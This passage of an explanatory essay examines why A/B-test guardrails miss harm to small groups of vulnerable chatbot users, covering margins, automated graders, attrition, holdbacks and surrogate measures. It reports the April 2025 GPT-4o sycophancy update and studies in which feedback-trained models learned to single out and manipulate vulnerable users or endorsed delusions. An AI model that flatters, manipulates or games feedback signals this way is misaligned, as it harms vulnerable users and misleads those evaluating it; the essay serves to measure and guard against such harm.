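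They also report that experimenters hesitate to make a metric a guardrail if it would require too many users. A count of rare harmful replies could easily be excluded for this reason. The company could instead make it a deterioration metric, which needs no margin, but the rule splits the significance level for these tests among all the metrics. With 14 tests and a total level of 5%, as in the simulations, each test gets about 0.36%. In the invented test with a million users per arm, this would reduce the chance of detecting the harm from 81% to 44%.

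### How companies set limits in practice

Typical guardrails measure broken software, annoyed customers or lost money. Spotify's *What is a Guardrail Metric?* lists crash rates, revenue, requests for customer support and the share of people who uninstall the app. It warns that inexperienced teams tend to set margins so tight that they block good features, or so loose that they miss real harm. According to the same page, Spotify rolls back 42% of its experiments, though this includes experiments in which the success metric failed to improve. A team may also release a change that worsens a guardrail metric if it decides that the gain is worth it.

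Airbnb built its guardrails to stop one team from improving its metrics at another team's expense. InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021) describes three checks. The first flags an experiment if a metric falls by more than a threshold $t$. The second requires the standard error to be smaller than a set fraction of $t$, such as $0.8t$, so that the experiment can't end with too little data. The third flags any statistically significant fall, however small, in especially sensitive metrics such as revenue. The system flagged about 25 experiments a month, and Airbnb stopped about five of them after a review.

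The threshold $t$ determines which results people review, so it gives weaker protection than a non-inferiority margin. If the standard error is $0.8t$ and an update truly lowers the metric by $t$, the estimate will fall short of the threshold half the time. Even a true drop of $2t$ will go unflagged at the first check about 11% of the time. Airbnb can also raise $t$ for experiments on a smaller share of users, so that they don't have to run longer than others. As a result, more harm may go unflagged in a small experiment than in a large one.

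Airbnb has a separate system for emergencies, which Lin, Ramasamy and colleagues describe in *How Airbnb safeguards changes in production*. It manages staged rollouts and automatically ends an experiment if a metric drops by more than 20%, with a corrected p-value of 0.01 or less. It works only during the first 24 hours, after which experimenters use fuller results. Airbnb applied it to over 85% of new experiments and credits it with helping to prevent dozens of incidents. According to *JourneyFormer* (2026), a new search-ranking model at Airbnb qualifies for release when the main business metrics rise significantly at the 5% level and no guardrail is broken, usually after a three-week test.

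### Why harm to a small group stays within the margin

These limits work well for a fault that affects many customers. For a small group, some of them can't work at all, and the proof is short. Take a metric that lies between 0 and 1 for every user, such as whether the person is satisfied. Let $p$ be the vulnerable group's share of users, $b$ the mean in that group and $a$ the mean among everyone else. The average effect is

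$$\delta = (1-p)(a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{old}}) + p\,(b_{\text{new}} - b_{\text{old}})$$

If the update harms only the vulnerable group and leaves everyone else as they were, the first term is zero. Since $b_{\text{old}}$ and $b_{\text{new}}$ both lie between 0 and 1, the difference between them can't be below $-1$. Therefore

$$\delta \ge -p$$

The overall mean can fall by at most $p$. If the margin is larger than $p$, harm to that group alone cannot breach it, however severe.

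Suppose the company tolerates a fall in satisfaction of half a percentage point, and 0.15% of its users are vulnerable. Even if all of them went from satisfied to dissatisfied, overall satisfaction would drop by only 0.15 points. With a million users per arm, the update would be almost certain to pass. A bigger test would make it even more likely to pass, because the true effect is within the margin. The update would be even further from Airbnb's emergency limit, which would end the experiment only if satisfaction fell by 20% of its former level. If half of all users are satisfied, losing every satisfied vulnerable user would lower satisfaction by at most 0.3% of that level.

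The company could tighten the margin, but the experiment would then need more users. In the earlier example, a 10-point fall in satisfaction among vulnerable users lowered the overall mean by 0.015 points. With a margin of 0.015 points, the company would need about 137 million users in each arm to pass harmless updates 80% of the time.

The same limit applies to counts of harmful replies, where a margin that looks strict can allow severe harm. With a margin of 0.10 percentage points, as in *PEETS*, the number of people who get a harmful reply could rise by almost 1,000 per million without breaching the guardrail. The share of vulnerable users affected would then rise from 9% to nearly 76%. Among 1.2 billion users, almost 1.2 million more people would get a harmful reply every two weeks.

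No formula can determine which margin is acceptable, so it helps to express the margin as a number of people before choosing it. A margin of 45 per million is 54,000 people at that scale, and testing it takes about 820,000 users per arm if harmless updates are to pass 80% of the time. A margin of 13.5 per million, which is a tenth of the old rate, is 16,200 people and takes about 9.2 million users per arm for the same pass rate.

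### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

These calculations all assume that the company has a metric that gets worse when users are harmed. OpenAI had no such metric when it released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, and it published an unusually detailed account of the mistake.

OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its models. A model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, OpenAI combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

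The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. The only warning came from expert testers. Some thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some disliked the change in its tone and style. OpenAI's staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but no evaluation in the release process measured it. The process also didn't yet include research on related problems, such as emotional reliance. OpenAI gave the favourable test results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

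OpenAI had completed the rollout by Friday, 25 April. The new model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company later said that the launch was "the wrong call" and that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals" to reveal the problem in enough detail.

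In November 2025 The New York Times published an account of events inside OpenAI. According to The Decoder's summary, the company had tested several versions of the update, and one labelled HH internally won because users came back to it more often. The team responsible for the model's tone tried HH, found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but managers approved it because they prioritised engagement. OpenAI said instead that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. In both accounts, the A/B results favoured the update and people who had talked to the model had doubts.

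The model's behaviour changed for ordinary users too, so a lack of statistical power doesn't explain this failure. Even a modest test could have detected a rise in flattery if anyone had measured it. OpenAI's A/B tests did use thumbs ratings, but these were less independent than they looked, because the update's training had rewarded replies that earned a thumbs-up. Good ratings in the test were therefore partly a sign that the training had worked, and only weak evidence that the replies had improved in any other respect.

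Spotify's rule would probably have recommended the release as well, because a success metric had improved and a guardrail for crashes or response times would not have been triggered. OpenAI has not published how many people the update harmed, or whether those in a crisis fared worse than others, so we can't tell from this episode how large the harm to a vulnerable group was. The episode does show that an update can do well in an A/B test and still change a model's behaviour for the worse.

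Another weakness of guardrails is that they compare an update only with the model it would replace, so an update can pass by being no worse than a bad predecessor. The version that OpenAI restored in the rollback had its own problems with sycophancy, according to The Decoder. Small declines can also add up. If five updates in a row each raised the rate of harmful replies by 10%, and each stayed within its margin, the final rate would be 61% higher than before the updates. A company can catch this drift by also comparing each update with a fixed reference model or a fixed limit on the total rate.

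### When harm raises the metric

So far, the harmed users have been less satisfied. If a harmful update makes them more satisfied, the guardrail metric improves. Suppose an update reinforces people's delusions and raises satisfaction among vulnerable users from 50% to 60%. A company with perfect labels for vulnerable users and 260,000 users per arm would have an 80% chance of finding a significant improvement in the group that the update harms. Adding more users would make the company more confident in the wrong conclusion that the update helps this group.

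Training on user feedback can produce such an update without anyone intending it. Williams and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, only 2% of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. The models learned to identify and manipulate those users while treating everyone else normally. Testers who talked to such a model as ordinary users would probably not notice the manipulation, and the model's ratings would be excellent.

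Data from real users are consistent with this. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for three kinds of what they called disempowerment: replies that could distort a person's beliefs about reality, replies that could replace the person's own moral judgement, and replies that took over personal decisions, for instance by scripting messages to a partner. In the most serious cases of distorted beliefs, Claude endorsed elaborate stories of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED", and people built further beliefs on each answer.

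The researchers then looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

Ratings differed depending on whether the person noticed the harm. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as someone acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written. Ratings were still above average when people had adopted false beliefs. They were well below average when Claude had distorted people's actions or moral judgements, probably because the researchers had often identified these cases by expressions of regret. Thumbs ratings may therefore work as a guardrail for harms that people recognise during the conversation, but they fail for delusions, where not recognising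 the harm is part of the problem.

These ratings come only from people who chose to give one, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. A randomised experiment can test this. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute in which online commenters had judged them in the wrong, then read a chatbot's reply that either took their side or did not. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o that was randomly assigned to treat their actions as justified or unjustified.

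| Outcome, sycophantic compared with non-sycophantic replies | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the model again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

A company that tracked only the metrics in the last two rows would have picked the sycophantic model. Asking people whether the chatbot was biased wouldn't have helped either, since they described the sycophantic version as objective or fair about as often as the other version.

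However, the sycophantic and non-sycophantic models differed more than most successive chatbot models do. In the live experiment, Cheng and colleagues instructed the non-sycophantic model to treat the person's behaviour as "morally unacceptable", so participants may have preferred the sycophantic model partly because they disliked being scolded. The researchers also chose fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing anyone, and they measured intentions right after the conversation, not what people later did. The participants weren't selected for vulnerability, and no measured personal trait significantly changed the effect. The experiments therefore show that users in general reward sycophancy, but not how much it harms people in a crisis.

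OpenAI met the same conflict when it withdrew GPT-4o altogether in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used the model every day, and that many protested. They found the newer GPT-5.2 cold, partly because OpenAI had added safeguards to detect possible health problems and discourage the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o. Attachment to a chatbot doesn't prove that it is harming the user, but a satisfaction guardrail measured in this group would have flagged the safeguards as harmful.

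### Counting bad replies with an automated grader

A company can make its guardrail depend much less on what users like by defining undesired responses, having another language model check the conversations in both arms for them, and counting the people who receive one. Such a guardrail would very likely have been useful in April 2025, even with an imperfect grader, because flattery had become so common.

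These events also seem frequent enough to count. Sharma and colleagues graded 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 and found severe potential for distorting reality in 0.076% of them. At that rate, the formula for rare events gives about 217,000 conversations per arm to detect a rise of one third, and 2.2 million to detect a rise of 10%. An experiment would need somewhat more than this because conversations by the same person are not independent, but a large chatbot company could easily collect enough.

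#### Errors that differ between the arms

If a grader makes the same mistakes in both arms, a larger test can make up for them. The more serious danger is a grader that reacts differently to the new model's style. Let $h$ be the true share of users who get a harmful reply, $s$ the share of them whom the grader catches, and $f$ the share of other users whom it wrongly flags. In each arm, the grader then reports

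$$\text{measured rate} = s\,h + f\,(1-h)$$

Suppose the grader catches 80% of the people who get a harmful reply from the old model. The updated model gives the same bad advice in warmer, more careful language, and the grader catches only 60%. Ignoring false flags, the grader counts 108 of the 135 people per million in the old arm and 108 of the 180 in the new one. The measured difference is therefore zero when the true difference is 45 people per million, and adding more users to the experiment would not correct the error.

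The grader's errors can just as easily make a harmless update look dangerous. If it wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 unharmed users of the old model but 1.5 in 10,000 of the new one, the new arm will have about 50 more false cases per million users, which is more than the 45 real ones in the invented example.

Sharma and colleagues saw signs of such sensitivity to style in a separate experiment with artificial conversations. Their grader sometimes classified replies differently for no apparent reason. It also classified replies with identical advice differently because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". Someone who wants to follow dangerous advice may ignore such a phrase. If the update made Claude use it more often, the guardrail metric could improve while the advice stayed the same.

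Cheng and colleagues faced a related problem when they measured how often 11 language models endorsed what people had done. Their grader, GPT-4o, could reliably distinguish explicit endorsements from explicit refusals to endorse, but not implicit endorsements from neutral replies. They therefore left the unclear replies out of the main results, which removed about 70% of a typical model's replies to general requests for advice. The overall finding held when they counted the unclear replies in other ways. But if the same method were used to compare two successive models, an update that only made endorsements less explicit would look less sycophantic.

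#### Checking the grader

The company can have clinicians check a sample of conversations from each arm, without telling them which model wrote the replies. Checking the flagged conversations takes fairly little work and shows how many flags are false. Finding the cases the grader missed is much harder. In the example with catch rates of 80% and 60%, the grader misses 27 people per million in the old arm and 72 in the new one. If clinicians read the conversations of 10,000 randomly chosen users from each arm, they would expect to find less than one missed case in either arm.

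If the company labelled the vulnerable users before the test, its reviewers can feasibly read the conversations of all 1,500 in each arm and find most of the missed cases. But the labels again raise privacy problems, and reviewers still disagree with each other. Even OpenAI's clinicians often graded the same reply differently.

High published accuracy can also hide missed severe cases. Sharma and colleagues used a four-level scale, from none to severe, and found that over 95% of the grader's ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is accurate enough to describe broad patterns, which was their purpose. But a grader that rated every severe case as moderate would also be within one level, and a guardrail that counted only severe cases would then count none. A cheaper model had screened the conversations first and kept almost 90% of those with any moderate or severe sign of trouble,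 so the rest never reached the main grader.

A grader can also become less accurate if developers use it both to train the model and to test it, because training will favour any reply that the grader scores well, including harmful ones that it fails to flag. The count of undesired responses can then fall faster than the harm does, much as thumbs ratings became less useful when OpenAI trained on them. Using a separate grader for the A/B test reduces this risk, though two graders built on similar language models may miss the same harms.

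Sometimes no single reply is bad enough to flag, so a grader that reads one reply at a time could miss the harm. In most groups of reality-distorting conversations in the Claude data, the distortion grew as the person asked for confirmation, got it and then made a bolder claim. Reading whole conversations solves part of the problem, but the study did not follow people from one conversation to the next.

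### Harms that nobody has defined

A grader counts only what its instructions describe. OpenAI conceded after the April rollback that "we can't predict every issue" and that real use helps it notice subtle changes in tone or style. Sycophancy is a poor example of an unforeseen harm, though, because OpenAI's staff knew about it and the company's published rules for model behaviour already discouraged it. Nobody had turned that knowledge into a release test. A company can fix this kind of gap by creating a metric for each harm it already knows about.

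A long list of guardrails moderately increases the number of users a test needs. With 20 guardrails, each with a margin of 45 people per million, Spotify's correction would raise that number from 820,000 to about 2.1 million per arm. ChatGPT has enough users for that, but a developer with 20 million users would have to put about a fifth of them in the test.

To find harms that are not on any list, someone has to look through conversations without knowing what to look for. Expert testers do this before a release, and in April 2025 they came closest to catching the problem, but a few people can have only a limited number of conversations. Software can extend the search. Sharma and colleagues had a language model write short descriptions of the conversations it had flagged, then grouped similar descriptions. They were looking for people who treated Claude as an authority, and were surprised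 to also find a group of conversations in which people insisted that Claude address them as "Master".

A company could group the conversations from both arms together in this way and check which groups are larger with the new model. If there were 500 groups, a Bonferroni correction would raise the threshold to about 3.9 standard errors. Detecting the harm in the invented example would then take about 3.5 million users per arm instead of 1.22 million, even if one group contained all the harmful replies and nothing else. If the software grouped the harmful replies with harmless conversations about the same subjects, the test would need many more users.

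## Harms that appear after the test has ended

Even a company with a metric for every known harm sees only what happens before its test ends. The invented test lasts two weeks, but people may use the same chatbot for years. A two-week result can differ from the lasting effect for four reasons:

- Novelty: people react to a change because it is new, and the reaction fades. In a British trial described below, participants first rated a chatbot that acted like a friend 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than one that kept its distance. By the twentieth conversation, the gap was 4 points.
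- Learning: users find out what a product is worth to them and change their habits. Google's users become less willing to click on search ads after seeing poor ones.
- Cumulative exposure: the effect builds up with use. In the British trial, a month of conversations with the friendlier chatbot made people more likely to want AI companionship in future. A single conversation had no detectable effect a month later.
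- Slow outcomes: the harm happens late, or the company learns of it late, as with official records of suicides.

A longer test can continue after the novelty of an update wears off and give users time to learn. It can show cumulative harm only if each user stays on the same model throughout, so a company that randomly picks a model for each conversation will miss this harm. To detect outcomes that develop slowly, the company has to keep tracking users after the test ends.

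Novelty can also make a good update look bad. In the British trial, the friendlier chatbot became slightly less engaging with each conversation, while the more distant one became slightly more engaging. A company that made its model less intimate to protect vulnerable users might therefore see ratings drop in a short test, even if many users would later get used to the change.

### Long experiments on websites and apps

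Google's search advertising team developed the best-known method for measuring what users learn. The team wanted to know whether the ads people saw changed their willingness to click on later ones. A long A/B test can't measure this directly because it mixes the learned change with the immediate effect of showing different ads. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explained in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that the learned change is often much smaller than the immediate effect, and that a seasonal shift in the immediate effect can hide it.

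One way to detect these harms is to add a post-period, in which both groups of users get the same version of the model after the test ends. Any remaining difference between the groups must come from what users experienced during the test. But the company can't measure this difference until the test is over, which can take months.

Their second solution gives results during the test. Each day, Google showed the new version to a fresh random set of browsers that had almost always had the old one. On any given day, this makes it possible to split the total effect in two:

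$$\bar{Y}_{\text{long}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{old}} = (\bar{Y}_{\text{long}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{fresh}}) + (\bar{Y}_{\text{fresh}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{old}})$$

- $\bar{Y}_{\text{long}}$ is the mean outcome for users who have had the new version since the test began.
- $\bar{Y}_{\text{fresh}}$ is the mean for users who have it only today.
- $\bar{Y}_{\text{old}}$ is the mean for users who still have the old version.

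The first difference on the right is the learned change, and the second is the immediate effect. A chatbot company could use the same design. Suppose that, two months into a test, harmful replies reach 9% of vulnerable users on the old model, 12% of those using the update for the first time, and 14% of those who have had it for two months. The immediate effect would be a rise of 3 percentage points, and the learned change would add another 2.

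Google followed users through ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case their willingness to click moved towards a new level, roughly along an exponential curve. If an update's effect is $S$ on the first day and $L$ in the long run, such a curve gives the effect after $t$ days as

$$\text{effect}(t) = L + (S - L)\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ measures how slowly users adjust. Suppose an update initially raises the share of people who use a chatbot each day by 1 percentage point, but eventually lowers it by half a point, and $\tau$ is 30 days. A two-week test would show an average gain of 0.7 points. The daily effect would turn negative after 33 days, but because of the early gains, the average over the whole test would stay positive for about 85 days. An analyst should therefore plot the effect by day instead of reporting only the overall average.

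*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold et al., 2015) traced users' declining interest in ads to the quality of the ads they had already seen or clicked. Google responded by giving more weight to quality in its ad auction and cutting the number of ads on mobile search by about half. Short tests might support the idea that more ads bring in more money, but the paper called this idea misguided in the long run. Each study usually took about three months, so even Google had few to learn from.

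In a year-long experiment, Facebook sent some users far fewer notifications. At first they used the site less, according to Smart Interface Design Patterns, a guide to web design. But in a passage quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023), Facebook's data scientists reported that usage gradually recovered, and that by the end these users were using Facebook more than the others. A company that judged the change by its early effect on usage would have rejected it.

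An effect can also grow over time without changing direction. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on almost 35 million listeners of the internet radio service Pandora. From June 2014 to April 2016, Pandora gave nine randomly chosen groups different numbers of ads, and the group with the most ads got more than twice as many as the group with the fewest. More ads led people to listen for fewer hours and on fewer days, and made them less likely to listen at all. After 21 months, listeners' sensitivity to ads was three times what a month-long experiment would have measured.

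Growth of this kind would make a guardrail less reliable. If a company tolerates a fall of 0.5 percentage points in some metric, and a month-long test measures a fall of 0.3 points, the update passes. If the effect later triples, the fall will be 0.9 points.

These experiments measured clicks, visits and listening, which software records automatically for every user. Harm to a person's mental health is harder to track over months, partly because the people affected may stop using the product.

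### When harmed users disappear

Two randomly formed groups stay comparable only if the analyst includes everyone assigned to them. Some people may leave or stop answering surveys, which researchers call attrition. If the update affects who does so, the remaining groups can differ in ways unrelated to how well the model serves them.

Suppose the company surveys the 1,500 vulnerable users in each arm. With the old model 900 of them are doing well, and with the update only 750 are:

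| | Old model | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Doing well | 900 | 750 |
| Doing badly | 600 | 750 |
| Doing well and answered the survey | 720 | 600 |
| Doing badly and answered the survey | 480 | 400 |
| Share doing well among those who answered | 60% | 60% |

The update has lowered the share doing well from 60% to 50%, but the survey shows no difference because many of the people the update harmed did not reply. The company can detect the problem by comparing response rates, which are 80% without the update and 67% with it. But if it has not labelled the vulnerable users, it will not be able to detect the 200 missing answers among a million people, because chance alone would typically produce a difference of several hundred.

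Statistical corrections for missing answers usually assume that people with the same recorded history are equally likely to reply, whatever their current state. That assumption fails if people stop replying because they are getting worse. A company running a live test knows who was assigned to each arm, so it can still count silence as an outcome. A rise in silent users would be a reason to investigate, though most people who stop using a chatbot do so because they have lost interest.

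Attrition can also make a harmful update look better over time. If the people most at risk have a bad experience in the first weeks and leave, the rate of harmful replies among the remaining users will fall. Counting harmful replies per assigned user avoids this error but misses anything that happens to people after they leave.

Someone who has a bad experience with a chatbot may use it less, but someone who becomes dependent on it will probably use it more. Usage alone is therefore a poor measure of harm.

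### Trials of chatbot use over several weeks

Few companies have published long experiments on how chatbots affect wellbeing, but academic and government researchers have run several lasting two to four weeks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, making nine groups. They measured loneliness, social contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

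The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. This comparison provides the strongest evidence about causation, but with about 327 people for each way of talking to the chatbot, only differences of about 0.22 standard deviations or more were likely to show up without adjusting for people's initial scores. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whatever their condition. This is only a correlation, because nobody was assigned to use the chatbot heavily. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier may have turned to the chatbot.

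Such correlations can be badly misleading. Goli and colleagues compared the results of their Pandora experiment with standard analyses of non-experimental data from the same service. Those analyses suggested that more ads would reduce paid subscriptions, but in the experiment more ads increased them.

Attrition may have hidden harm in the MIT and OpenAI trial as well. Only 39% of the 2,539 people who enrolled reached the final sample. The researchers excluded anyone who missed the daily task three days in a row in any week, or who averaged fewer than ten messages per session. The results would also omit anyone who withdrew because of a bad experience. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it could compare kinds of use but not show whether chatbot use in general did harm.

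Its participants may also not have included the most intense users, since the researchers watched for extreme use and saw none. In a companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges. To study such users, they had to deliberately select the 1,000 people who sent the most messages in ChatGPT's advanced voice mode on a given day.

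#### A chatbot that acts like a friend

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and the University of Oxford ran a larger trial in 2025, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers altered the internal activations of an open model, Llama 3.1, to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The most relationship-seeking version joked, showed simulated emotion and talked about itself as a friend might, while the least was cold and formal. They assigned 1,996 British adults to five versions, about 400 to each. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or government policy.

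The friendlier versions lost much of their initial appeal, but participants' attachment to them did not fade. Each week, participants reported how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. This sadness grew over time with all versions, but faster with the friendlier ones. Much of the growth came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may partly reflect the end of the trial. The friendlier versions also raised participants' stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future by about 6 points out of 100.

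Kirk and colleagues then looked for people who wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less, a pattern they treated as an early sign of dependency. About 23% of participants showed it. For every 23 people given a friendlier version instead of a colder one, one additional person showed the pattern. This is a net difference, so the friendlier version pushed at least that share of people into the pattern. A company could detect a difference of that size with about 1,450 people per arm, if they stayed for a month and answered a weekly survey. Kirk and colleagues did not show that the pattern leads to clinical dependence.

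The friendlier versions had no detectable effect on average emotional health. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but a very small average effect. But if a friendlier model lowered emotional health by two standard deviations among 0.15% of people, the average would fall by only 0.003 standard deviations.

#### Two trials from 2026

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues tested sycophancy, the kind of behaviour that OpenAI had released by mistake in April 2025, in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). For three weeks, 1,364 American adults either discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or were not assigned a chatbot. Compared with users of the neutral version, users of the sycophantic version found their conversations more helpful and felt better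 afterwards, but reported less satisfaction with their real social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

An ordinary A/B test would record the good ratings but miss this decline, because it doesn't measure the rest of people's lives. The difference is small, though, and the researchers had planned satisfaction as an exploratory measure. The effects on their main outcomes were no stronger among people with weaker social networks, which is mildly reassuring about that form of vulnerability but isn't evidence about people in a crisis.

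In the most recent trial, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*). Most of them used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, whose members also met more people in person. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference was 0.16. By then, people in the two-week group also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, effects that were not significant when the ban ended. A study that stopped on the last day of the ban would have missed these later effects.

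The follow-up is much like Google's post-period, since both groups were free to use AI again. The match is imperfect because people in the two-week group said they were still using AI less. The trial also points to a harm that an A/B test of two models can't detect. If using any chatbot makes people slightly lonelier, the effect will be the same in both arms and cancel out.

Attrition weakens these results too. In the two-week group, 85.9% of people completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% in the other group, perhaps because the longer ban paid much more. In the worst case, the additional people who stayed were the least lonely in their group. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, removing them would raise that group's average loneliness by about a quarter of a standard deviation, more than enough to reverse the result. However, Zhao and colleagues' estimates changed little when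 they reweighted the data to account for dropout. The researchers also recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those most attached to it.

#### Whether these trials could detect harm to a small group

None of the four trials could have detected a serious harm confined to people in a crisis. The last column below gives the number of participants who would show signs of suicidal planning at the weekly rate OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT users, 0.15%.

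| Trial | Participants | Length | What the researchers varied | Expected number with signs of suicidal planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Text or voice, and type of conversation | 1.5 |
| Kirk and colleagues | 1,996 | 4 weeks | How much the model sought a relationship | 3.0 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | 3 weeks | Sycophancy | 2.0 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 2 weeks | Days without AI | 0.9 |

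These few people would also be spread across several groups. More people would go through a crisis over a month than in a week, but too few to change the conclusion. The trials are good evidence about small effects on ordinary users and help identify what a company should measure.

A trial that recruited only vulnerable people would need far fewer participants. If an update lowered their wellbeing by half a standard deviation, the trial could detect this with about 63 people in each arm. A trial that recruited people at random would need about 42,000 per arm to include that many vulnerable people. But giving people in a crisis a model suspected of harming them would be hard to justify, and enough supervision to keep them safe might also prevent the harm the trial was meant to measure.

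### Holdbacks

A company can keep measuring an update after launch by leaving a random group of users, called a holdback, on the old version. It can compare them with everyone else at any later date, which gives novelty effects time to fade and cumulative harms time to appear. Because users are just using the product as usual, the company doesn't have to pay them to take part.

Facebook keeps a permanent group of this kind. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis and colleagues explain that the company runs thousands of A/B tests every day and excludes some users from all of them to measure the tests' combined long-term effect. They used this group for a nine-year study of how online ads affect consumers.

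A holdback can be large enough to study very rare outcomes. If OpenAI kept 1% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users on an old model for a year, the holdback would contain 12 million people. At the American suicide rate, about 1,680 of them would die by suicide. With complete records of deaths, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting a suicide rate about 7% higher among the other users.

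#### How updates make a holdback stale

Chatbot companies rarely leave a model unchanged for a year. OpenAI's five major updates to GPT-4o came about ten weeks apart. In ten weeks, only about 320 people in the holdback would die by suicide, so the company could reliably detect a rise only if it were about 16% or larger. When the next update arrives, everyone outside the holdback moves to it, and the comparison then measures the combined effect of both updates. After a year, a difference might come from any of the five updates or from a combination of them.

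To isolate the lasting effect of one update, the company would have to keep two random groups of users on fixed versions, one from just before the update and one from just after, while everyone else kept receiving new updates. Doing this for every update would mean running many old models at once. The company could instead run a single long holdback, as at Facebook, which can show that a year of changes has made users worse off but not which change to undo.

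Holdbacks also lose participants, because people kept on the old model may hear about the new one and open another account, or switch to a competitor. If the update fixes a safety problem, the holdback leaves some vulnerable users without the fix. A company could reasonably end the experiment early for that reason, but would then lose evidence on whether the fix worked in the long run.

#### Why the evidence arrives after the harm

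A holdback protects only the people in it. Suppose an update raised the suicide rate by 7%, and the company needed the full year to detect it. With almost 1.19 billion people on the new model, about 11,600 more people would have died by then. A long A/B test before launch exposes far fewer people, but it delays every update by months, including those that would make the model safer.

Neither method can prevent the first exposure, since nobody can observe the effect of three months' use until someone has used the model for that long. To act sooner, a company needs a measurement from the first days of use that reliably predicts later effects.

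## Early measures that stand in for later outcomes

A surrogate is an early measure that stands in for an outcome that comes too late to observe. Cancer researchers may judge a drug by whether it shrinks tumours, since survival takes years to measure. Similarly, a chatbot company could use the number of harmful replies in a two-week test to forecast crises over the next six months. The forecast's accuracy depends on how well harmful replies predict crises, and an update can make them a poor predictor.

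### What makes a surrogate valid

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the standard definition in 1989. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, quote his requirement that a test for an effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. For this to hold, the surrogate $S$ has to predict the outcome $Y$, and it also has to capture everything the treatment does to the outcome:

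$$P(Y \mid S, \text{arm}) = P(Y \mid S)$$

In other words, once we know a person's value of $S$, knowing which arm they were in tells us nothing more about $Y$.

In the invented test, 9% of vulnerable users get a harmful reply with the old model and 12% with the update. If 10% of those who get one have a crisis within six months, compared with 2% of the rest, and these risks are the same in both arms, the crisis rate is 2.72% with the old model and 2.96% with the update. The entire difference of 0.24 percentage points comes from the additional harmful replies, so harmful replies are a valid surrogate for crises in this example.

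Now suppose the update also makes people withdraw from their friends, which no grader records, and the crisis risk among people who got no harmful reply rises from 2% to 3%. The overall crisis rate with the update is then 3.84%. The true increase is 1.12 points, nearly five times the increase predicted from harmful replies. Yet in both arms, people who got a harmful reply are still more than three times as likely to have a crisis as people who didn't. The surrogate therefore predicts individual outcomes well but badly underestimates the update's effect.

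Few measures meet Prentice's criterion exactly. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes it as a very high and probably unrealistic standard.

### The heart drugs that raised deaths

The best-known failure of a surrogate comes from cardiology. After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppress these beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether those drugs also save lives.

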